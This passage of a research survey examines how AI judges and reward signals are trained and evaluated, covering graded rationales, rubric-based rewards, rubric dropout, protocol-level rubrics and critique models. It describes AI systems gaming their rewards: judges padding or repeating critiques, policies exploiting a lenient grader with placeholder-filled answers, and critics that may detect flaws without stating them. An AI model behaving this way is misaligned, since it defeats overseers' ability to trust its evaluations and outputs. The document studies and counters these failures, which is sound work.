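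| Judge | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Checkable tests | Chat tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | – | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8 billion, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8 billion, verdict and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14 billion, before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
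| 14 billion, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14 billion, verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

Verdict-only training clearly damaged the larger judge's reasons, raising its spurious correctness by 7 to 9 points on all three benchmarks that Lai and colleagues used. The smaller judge changed much less and improved slightly on HelpSteer3. Grading the reasons reduced spurious correctness at both sizes but barely affected the smaller judge's label accuracy.

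At both sizes, the judge with graded reasons produced a better policy than the verdict-only judge, both on the checkable tests and in chat. But no judge improved the policy's average on the checkable tests. All the overall gains came from chat, where another language model did the grading.

The sharpest exception to the pattern is IFBench, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions. The policy scored 32.0% before training. Training with the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 35.0%, but training with the verdict-only judge lowered it to 30.3%, and training with the graded-reasons judge lowered it to 26.9%. With either trained judge at 14 billion parameters, the policy scored 31.6%. Lai and colleagues don't explain the fall. One possibility is that the reference rationales focused on content and rarely mentioned the kind of detail that IFBench checks.

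They also report that spurious correctness predicts which judges will be useful. On HelpSteer3, policy quality had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of judgments that had both the right verdict and the right reasons, but only 0.37 with label accuracy alone. These correlations appear to cover only seven judges, though, and most of the difference comes from one of them, RRM-32B. This judge, which came from another project, had a label accuracy of 74.7% and spurious correctness of 59.0%, and the policy trained with it collapsed. Without RRM-32B, the correlations for the six judges in the table are about 0.90 and 0.81. RRM-32B shows that an accurate judge can be a bad trainer, but the evidence that label accuracy is nearly useless in general is weak.

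### Lucky verdicts and scarce critiques

Spurious correctness is common partly because a pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts. If it finds the decisive reason in 50 of 100 pairs and guesses in the other 50, it will get about 75 verdicts right, and a third of those will be lucky. If each guess had a 1% chance of success, as it might for a math problem with a numerical answer, only about 1% of the correct answers would be lucky.

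*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and measures how often this happens. On competition math problems, models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3, the critique failed to match the human ones for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts. When a verdict was wrong, the critique was nearly always flawed too, so the method gives no bonus for reasons when the verdict is wrong.

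However, human critiques are scarce. The project had them for about 36,000 pairs and had only labels for another 128,000. In a smaller trial, rewarding reasons where critiques existed and verdicts elsewhere worked worse than ignoring the critiques. The researchers attribute this to conflicting reward signals. To solve this, they trained a meta-judge to predict the reward on the pairs with critiques, then used it to supply the missing bonuses on the rest.

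A fixed meta-judge became less accurate as the judge's writing changed during training. Updating the meta-judge at every step with fresh judgments of the pairs that had human critiques kept it accurate. In the trial, this worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. In the full project, the extra grading lengthened each training step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter judge and by 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

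Grading the reasons improved verdicts modestly. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 63.4% with graded reasons and 61.6% without them. The paper gives the first figure as 64.8%, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists. The difference was larger when the judges were used to train policies. After 100 training steps, four large models compared the two policies' responses. They preferred the policy trained with the graded-reasons judge 52% of the time and the other 39%, with the rest tied. The preferred policy's responses were also shorter, so length can't explain the preference.

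The graded-reasons judge also had a larger vocabulary, using 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the same test pairs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only judge. It wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. This resembles the spread of one-sided praise that Wang and colleagues found, although the two projects used different base models and grading methods.

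### Closing loopholes in the reward

A judge can also learn to exploit a reward for reasons. The same project first measured how many of the human points a judge had found, and the judge wrote more and more critiques to raise its chances of a match. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. The researchers switched to the F1 score, which also penalizes unmatched points. Late in training, the judge began repeating the same critique, so they told the grader to give no credit to repetitive text.

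In *RIGHTDIFF*, published in November 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues tested such safeguards separately. Their judge lists the differences between two responses, marks each one as material or not, turns the material ones into criteria, and uses them to evaluate both responses. The reward multiplies verdict correctness by a score for how well the judge's claims match the reference's points. Claims and points are matched one-to-one, and the number of claims is limited, so if the reference has four points, only the judge's first four claims count.

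The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter judge after imitation and after several kinds of reinforcement learning. The additive version adds the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them, so the judge gets some reward for good reasons even when its verdict is wrong.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
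| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Then verdict-only reward | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Then additive reward | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Then gated reward, no limit on claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Then gated reward, no one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Then full gated reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Verdict-only training improved the judge on RewardBench but made it worse on RM-Bench, where style often favors the wrong response. It also nearly doubled the judge's spurious correctness. These results are what one would expect if the judge had learned a shortcut. Because every version started from the same judge and trained on pairs from the same pool, the results are also the most direct evidence so far that the form of the reward itself matters.

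Every version had also imitated 50,000 evaluations by a much larger Qwen model before reinforcement learning. In the other projects, the verdict-only judges never learned from the reference reasons, so some of the benefit there might have come from exposure to those reasons, whether or not they were graded. That explanation is less likely here, although only the versions with graded reasons used the references for the 5,000 pairs in the final stage.

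The safeguards had smaller effects. Without the limit, the judge listed more than twice as many differences, but its RM-Bench score fell by less than a point. Gating made more difference than either matching rule. On RM-Bench, the additive reward closed only about half the gap between verdict-only training and the full reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also reports worse results from rewarding reasons attached to wrong verdicts.

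### Whose reasons count as right

All of these results depend on the references. In R-Align, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and also served as the meta-judge in the tests. When Lai and colleagues tested it as a judge, it had by far the lowest spurious correctness, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, with GPT-5 next at 11.7%. On a set of crowd preferences, it agreed with the voters less often than most of the other large models, but when it agreed, its reasons failed the test only 1.6% of the time. Its reasons were almost bound to resemble the references, because it had written the references itself.

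This circularity undermines the comparison between two Qwen judges less, since Gemini 3 Pro graded both. But only one of them was trained on references written by Gemini 3 Pro, so lower spurious correctness partly means reasoning more like Gemini 3 Pro. In a human check of 53 judgments, Gemini 3 Pro usually agreed with people about whether a judge's reasons matched the reference (an F1 score of 0.90). The check did not test whether the references were good.

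Some of the reference reasons may be unreliable. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined several annotators' comments. For most of the other data, it justified a known label, the same answer-directed procedure that harmed the math models. If it found no important difference between the responses, it was instructed to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. When an annotator had preferred a response for its bullet points, the reference could therefore present that shortcut as a valid reason.

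Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding the label from the model that wrote their references and discarding evaluations that reached the wrong verdict. Some evaluations that reached the right verdict by luck must still have passed the filter. The judge, the model that wrote its references and its meta-judge were also all Qwen models. Even in the test of "human consensus" reasons, another Qwen model prepared the references from pairs on which the annotators agreed.

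Even an accurate reference may leave out good reasons. In one example from Wang and colleagues, two responses list a video-game character's fighting moves. The worse one says "novelists" instead of "movelist" and misspells the character's name. The verdict-only judge objected to both errors but scored zero, because the annotators' three points were about the game's title, inconsistent formatting and a missing section. The judge's reasons were true and favored the right response, though they were perhaps less important than the annotators'.

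People also differ in their reasons when they agree on the answer. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studied annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. They often gave different kinds of reason for the same label, though annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually agreed on the label. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found very different explanations for the same label in about 13% of items. The problem is probably worse for judges comparing two long chatbot responses, which offer many more things to notice than two sentences do.

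Lai and colleagues accept that a strict comparison could penalize valid alternatives, but consider the problem mostly theoretical because the strongest models rarely fail their test. That argument is weakened by the possibility that strong language models may agree with one another more than with people. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 12% had reasons that failed R-Align's test, and 26% had reasons that failed the comparison with human critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. The best models that Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the annotators' points. These measures are not equivalent, because R-Align's test covers only the decisive factors, but a figure for spurious correctness clearly means little without the reference and the grading rule used to produce it.

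### Grading reasons without a reference

An alternative is to ask a language model directly whether a judge's reasons are sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly without a reference and 92% when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. The much cheaper GPT-5 mini went from 49% to 86%. The sample is tiny, but the gap is large, so the project used the human critiques already in HelpSteer3 as its reference. Even with a human critique to compare against, GPT-5 mini, the grader that supplied the reward, misjudged one critique in seven.

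Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, replace the single question with three narrower checks. They object that a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while resting on false claims. Their system, DeCert, breaks a judge's rationale into claims and checks whether the responses support each claim and whether each conclusion follows from earlier ones. It treats a claim as only as reliable as the weakest claim it depends on. A language model that hasn't seen the rationale lists the important issues, and DeCert checks how many of them the rationale covers. Finally, it calculates whether the verified claims are enough to support the verdict.

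The quality score is the cube root of the product of the three results, so one low result reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A rationale that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, compared with an average of 0.63. DeCert then trains the judge to prefer better-supported judgments, even among those that reach the same correct verdict.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge trained this way averaged 64.1% across RM-Bench and a strict version of JudgeBench, which requires the right verdict with the responses in both orders. A judge trained on verdicts from the same data averaged 60.9%. Sun and colleagues also tested R-Align's 8-billion-parameter judge, which averaged 60.7%. That judge had different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two ways to grade reasons. Its score does fit R-Align's own results at that size, where grading the reasons changed the reasons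 considerably but barely changed label accuracy.

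## Rubrics as a training signal

A rationale explains a verdict already reached, so its author can pick reasons to suit the verdict. A rubric can be written before the verdict, and if its author hasn't seen the responses, they can't tailor the criteria to favor one of them.

Developers use rubrics in three ways. They can give an overseer a finished rubric as part of its input, so that it learns to apply whatever criteria it receives. They can train the overseer to write useful criteria of its own. Or they can have it check each criterion separately and combine the marks into a reward for a policy model.

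### What a criterion fixes and what it leaves free

The usual reward is the weighted average from the bridge example,

R = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the response satisfies criterion i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. The weights there were 3 for the word limit, 3 for correct dates, 2 for reporting the closure and 1 for smooth prose. Suppose a policy model learns to shorten summary B to 48 words but still gives the date as 13 March. The table shows its reward with and without the date criterion.

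| Summary | Full rubric | No date criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B, 70 words and wrong date | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B cut to 48 words, still the wrong date | 0.67 | 1 |

The verdict "A is better" is consistent with a rule that shorter summaries are always better. The word-limit criterion rules that out because it gives a 20-word summary and a 48-word one the same mark.

A rubric covers only what its author thought to include. If it has no criterion for the date, the shortened B earns as much as A. If all the summaries in a training group satisfy the other three criteria, they all receive the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that group, even if half the dates are wrong. An annotator who compared A with the shortened B would still choose A, so a bare verdict would penalize the error without identifying it.

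### Learning to apply a given rubric

Early fine-tuned judges mostly learned one general idea of what makes a response better. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an evaluator to judge responses by criteria the user supplies, such as whether a reply is playful and humorous.

The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, each describing a criterion and what earns each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and wrote 20 instructions for each one. It wrote five responses to each instruction, one aimed at each score, with feedback to justify the score. The evaluator, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, receives the instruction, the response, the rubric and a reference answer that deserves a 5. It learns by imitation to write the feedback and then the score. Each score occurs equally often in the data, and the researchers kept answer lengths similar across scores so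 that length would not predict the label.

On 45 rubrics, the evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human evaluators' scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reference answer, which most judges of open-ended responses don't have, probably explains part of this result. Kim and colleagues included it so that the evaluator could compare a response with a good answer instead of solving the task itself. With summary A as a reference, for instance, an evaluator could spot the date in B without opening the article.

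### Learning to write criteria

Users can't write a rubric for every prompt, so later overseers write their own. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether this helps an ordinary model. GPT-4o and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model judged responses without criteria, with their own criteria, and with filtered criteria written by GPT-4o. The filter kept criteria only if the resulting scores matched the known label. The table shows percent accuracy on difficult chat comparisons and on responses to precise instructions.

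| Judge | Criteria | Chat | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 2 | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-written criteria helped only Gemma, and only on chat. Filtered criteria helped in every case, but the filter used the correct labels. The experiment therefore shows that useful criteria exist, but not that a model can find them without knowing the label.

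The resulting judge, DeepSeek-GRM, learns to write its criteria as part of each judgment. It lists the criteria, writes a critique based on them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. It first trains on sampled judgments that reached the right verdict, excluding pairs that the sampling model always got right. Reinforcement learning then gives a judgment a reward of 1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. This is still verdict-only supervision, so a poor list of criteria can earn full credit.

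For some of the imitation data, the researchers told the model which response was best. The model then sometimes cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks. This resembles the damage that answer-directed reasoning did to the math models.

Writing new criteria for each judgment has a clear advantage when a model judges the same responses several times, because each attempt may cover something the others missed. One list of criteria might check the date and another the word limit. DeepSeek-GRM can add up the scores from these attempts, and a separate scalar model, trained to recognize correct judgments, guides how they are combined.

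Another approach derives the criteria from known preferences. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that most examples in an existing rubric dataset had at least seven criteria, many of them redundant. Randomly deleting a few criteria from the training data and retraining the reward model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

Their method has a large Qwen model analyze the chosen and rejected responses separately, quoting the relevant words from the instruction and the response. The model then writes a short rubric that accounts for the difference. The researchers keep the rubric only if it leads a judge to the known label. A smaller model learns from 3,000 such examples to write rubrics for new pairs.

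With these rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge without further training scored 86.1% on RM-Bench and 81.1% on its Hard comparisons. DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, scored 72.7% and 57.0%. Fine-tuning the Qwen judge on another 3,000 examples barely changed its RM-Bench results, so the rubrics accounted for most of its performance there.

But the rubric writer sees both responses before writing the rubric. For the bridge summaries, it could write the criterion "Gives the closing date as 3 March", which is practically a verdict. *RIGHTDIFF* also builds its criteria from the differences within a pair. Chen and colleagues' survey classifies such rubrics separately from those based on the task or on outside knowledge. A pair-specific rubric can make a comparison more accurate, but it may miss flaws in the next response to the same prompt.

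### When rubrics mislead the judge

A judge that relies on a bad rubric can do worse than one without a rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter judges on 5,000 preference pairs to reason before choosing, rewarding only the final verdict. They then gave the judges rubrics from different sources. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Judge | Based on Tülu 3 | Based on Qwen3 |
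|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Trained on verdicts, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| The same judge with self-written rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| The same judge with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Trained on helpful and misleading rubrics | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Self-written rubrics hurt the weaker judge and barely helped the stronger one. To find out why, the researchers took 300 pairs from the Hard part of RM-Bench and had GPT-5 rate several rubrics for each. Good rubrics raised the Tülu judge's accuracy from 50.3% to 58.5%, and bad ones lowered it to 39.6%. The Qwen judge's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 74.7% with good rubrics and fell to 49.3% with bad ones. GPT-5's ratings depended partly on whether a rubric separated the chosen response from the rejected one, so these figures show how strongly rubrics can sway a judge, rather than the accuracy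 achievable without the labels.

The large gain from the bigger model's rubrics is also ambiguous. On JudgeBench, those rubrics raised the Tülu judge's score from 35.8% to 59.2%, about what the Qwen judge scored without rubrics. The bigger model had seen both responses, so it may have solved some of the problems itself and passed on its verdict as yes-or-no questions.

C2, the method in the last row of the table, needs only preference labels. For each pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and C2 measures how each one changes a judge's margin, the log-probability of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one. Suppose a judge of the bridge summaries gives the right verdict, A, a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, for a margin of 0.41. A rubric about dates raises the probability to 0.9 and the margin to 2.20, so it counts as helpful. A rubric that rewards detail lowers the probability to 0.3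 and the margin to −0.85, so it counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers the probability to 0.55 counts as neither, because the verdict is still right.

Kawabata and Sugawara keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair and train the rubric writer to prefer the helpful one. They reward the judge for reaching the right verdict and for recognizing whether its rubric is helpful or misleading. In use, the judge ignores a rubric it classifies as misleading and judges without it.

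Misleading examples were the most valuable part of the training. Leaving them out lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks by 3.6 points for Tülu and 2.8 for Qwen, more than removing either the trained writer or the trained judge. The models that learned from highlighted evidence similarly needed examples of what to ignore. When nine out of ten rubrics were bad, C2 scored 70% with Qwen, while the verdict-trained judge scored 52%. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much text per judgment, but it still beat the verdict-trained judges by 2 to 3 points when they used the same amount of computation for majority voting.

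### Model-written and human-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more accurate judges are when they are given human-written criteria. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each of 1,147 response pairs. They saw only the instruction, not the responses, so they could not write criteria to favor one response. The table shows the accuracy of some of the judges tested.

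| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across all seven judges, human rubrics beat self-written ones by 22 to 28 points. More computation didn't close the gap; GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per pair.

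The model-written rubrics left out much of what people considered essential. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced didn't match any human one. Unmatched criteria aren't necessarily wrong, but some were plainly harmful. For example, one user asked what $120,000 would grow to in savings over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so favored a response that assumed 3%.

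Even with human rubrics, the judges made mistakes. One instruction was to write a screenplay about a real quarterback from the National Football League (NFL). One response featured a fictional quarterback, and the other used a real one but put him in college football and was not in screenplay format. The judge noted that both failed the NFL requirement, but it treated this essential requirement as just one criterion among several and chose the response that satisfied more criteria overall.

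These gaps are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult cases, including pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Several judges without rubrics scored below chance. The benchmark is good evidence that models often miss the decisive criterion when appearances are misleading, but weaker evidence of how often appearances mislead in ordinary use.

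### Preferences that criteria don't capture

Even a careful rubric writer can include only the preferences that can be put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues estimated how much this leaves out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with records of what people did with them, such as upvoting a story, merging a code change or citing a paper.

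For each of 42 prediction tasks, the researchers trained three kinds of model. The first used only the results of programs, such as whether a code change passed its tests. The second added a language model's marks on written criteria. The third could also read the text itself, so it could learn preferences that no criterion described. They compared the models by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

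For upvotes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share is 0.165 divided by 0.292, or 57%.

By this measure, stated criteria accounted for at least 85% of predictable preference in code, math, journalism and law, and for 61–85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. The share also varied with the kind of judgment. Editors' best-of lists of stories showed no gap between stated criteria and predictable preference, while popular votes were generally the hardest to express as criteria. In peer review, criteria accounted for 64% of what was predictable about prizes and 58% of what was predictable about citations.

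The researchers could have missed some criteria, though they searched for more with four automatic methods and continued until new criteria stopped helping. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, against an estimated ceiling of 0.668. Better instructions for the judge added at most 0.05 on any task, and a better judge added at most about 0.03.

It's harder to rule out that the full model learned shortcuts. As the researchers found and controlled for more features unrelated to quality, such as the time of a post, the full model's AUC on the stories fell toward 0.73, which would raise the articulated share to about 70%. Also, no field expert wrote a rubric for the study, and the RubricBench results suggest that people might have found criteria that the automatic methods missed.

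Still, when the full model and the criteria model picked different papers from a group as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. This is the best argument for keeping bare verdicts in an overseer's training, because they can convey preferences that nobody has managed to state. But an unstated preference and a shortcut look the same in the data, since both predict the label and neither appears in the rubric.

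### When a policy learns the rubric

A policy trained on a fixed rubric can learn to score higher without writing better responses. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues showed how this develops. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini checked the responses against the rubric criteria, and the weighted average was the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

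On the medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

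The policy was exploiting a lenient judge, GPT-4o mini, as well as an incomplete rubric. Late in the medical run, GPT-4o mini and the stronger judge disagreed on about 40% of all criteria in the same direction, with GPT-4o mini giving a pass and the stronger judge a fail. The reverse almost never happened.

The proposed fix, rubric dropout, removes a random share of the criteria at each training step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. On average this only rescales an answer's advantage, but it makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 3 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of three. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 1.5 points, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first answer and 0.87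 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout works, not as an established mechanism.

Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Scores still declined, but more slowly, and the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Smaller models benefited less consistently, and each result comes from a single run. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

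Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping them together raises that to 50%, and this version gave better results at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the medical score to 27.0%.

### Criteria that must hold together

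*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the item scores. A weighted sum lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy marks elsewhere. The researchers demonstrated this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Mentioning an extra checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

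Their alternative, protocol-level rubrics, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it satisfies every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response meets a stated condition, such as delaying urgent care.

For the bridge summaries, one group might contain the word limit and the dates, with a combined weight of 6, and the other might contain the closure and smooth prose, with a combined weight of 3. The shortened B with the wrong date now scores 3/9, or 0.33, instead of 0.67, because fixing the length earns no credit unless the date is also right.

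With grouping, the policy also gains most by improving on its weakest criterion. Suppose it keeps to the word limit 90% of the time and gets the date right 20% of the time, independently. Under the sum, a one-point improvement in either rate adds 0.33 points to the expected reward. With grouping, a one-point improvement in the date rate adds 0.60 points, and the same improvement in the length rate adds 0.13.

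The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with several versions of the reward. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which are the kind of criteria that training rewards. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
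|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. The policy answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness, because much shorter answers did no better.

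Protocol-level rubrics recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness, which still left the policy far below the untrained model. Because the groups' scores are added together, the policy can still earn more reward by including extra material. In the last row of the table, a judge that read the entire checklist and gave one overall score did as well as the elaborate grouping, which casts doubt on the value of scoring criteria separately. In medicine, at least, the rubric worked better as guidance for the judge than as a list of items with separate rewards.

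The damage also depends on the task. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. It rose by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers couldn't establish why. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered only 3.2 points, while the rewritten protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5.

Imitation avoided the problem in medicine. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on example answers released with the rubric dataset, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its HealthBench score was about the same as that of the model trained on protocol-level rubrics. But it lost 5.7 points on multiple-choice medical exam questions, while the rubric-trained model lost almost nothing.

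## Free-form critiques as a training signal

A critique has to help someone improve the work, whereas a rationale only has to give the reasons for a verdict. A critique must therefore identify a real flaw and describe it well enough for a reader or a model to fix it. "B is inaccurate" is a sound reason to prefer summary A to summary B, but the writer of B can't tell from it which fact to check. "B should explain why the bridge closed" is clear advice, but it is wrong if the article being summarized gives no explanation. "The bridge closed on 3 March, not 13 March" identifies a real error and gives the correction.

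A critic can raise flaws that no rubric lists, but this freedom makes critiques hard to grade. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* grades them by how well they match human critiques, and *EnGRICH* (2026) refines this method by splitting each critique into single claims. Another method rewards a critic for convincing a judge, but it can also reward false objections. Researchers have also trained critics to imitate critiques, ranked critiques by quality, given them to reward models, and measured the revisions that follow them. A critic can succeed under each of these methods without finding the flaw.

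### Knowing that an answer is flawed and saying why

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text. One summary of a story set in the video game Minecraft, for example, called the setting a medieval kingdom, and the critique said the summary should mention the game.

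People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, they found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers of these misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the additional critiques were not mostly mistakes.

The same model also learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had flaws, so the researchers could compare how well it detected flaws with how well it stated them. The model wrote two answers to each question. In one test, the researchers used its yes-or-no output to choose the answer less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious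 flaw. If the yes-or-no output leads to better choices than the critiques do, the model can apparently detect flaws that it doesn't state.

In "Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators", a model's critiques selected worse answers than its direct judgments of answer quality did, both for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model assigns true or false to variables. Critiques selected better answers in six-digit addition and in RACE, a reading comprehension test. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew. The comparison favored critiques, because people discarded the invalid ones.

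The gap doesn't prove that the model had knowledge it failed to express, because it may have used a shortcut to predict that flaws existed without identifying a specific flaw. The researchers suggest that, with summaries, the model might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's summaries often draw criticism.

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later measured a related gap between judging an answer correctly and helping to fix it. It trained two 14-billion-parameter critics to imitate about 10,000 critiques by a larger model, keeping only those that judged the answer correctly. A policy model then used the critics' feedback to revise its answers to AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems.

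| Critic | Correct judgments | Policy accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5, after imitation | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Qwen, untrained | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| R1-Qwen, after imitation | 78.9% | 51.4% |

Training by imitation made the Qwen2.5 critic's judgments far more accurate but hardly improved the revisions. The trained critics usually located an error, then gave vague advice or restated the problem. The gain in accuracy may also be less impressive than it looks, because the policy's first answers were right only 14.4% of the time. If the test answers were right equally often, a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right about 86% of the time. A critic trained this way can therefore learn the form of a critique, and perhaps a habit of rejecting answers, without learning to give useful advice.

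### Flaws found and flaws invented

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, learned from human rankings of critiques. As *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

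The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Someone comparing critiques of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure objection is true, or may overlook a serious bug that every critique missed. With a known bug, the person can at least check which critiques found it. Contractors agreed less often about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

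On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second annotators without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. Part of this difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

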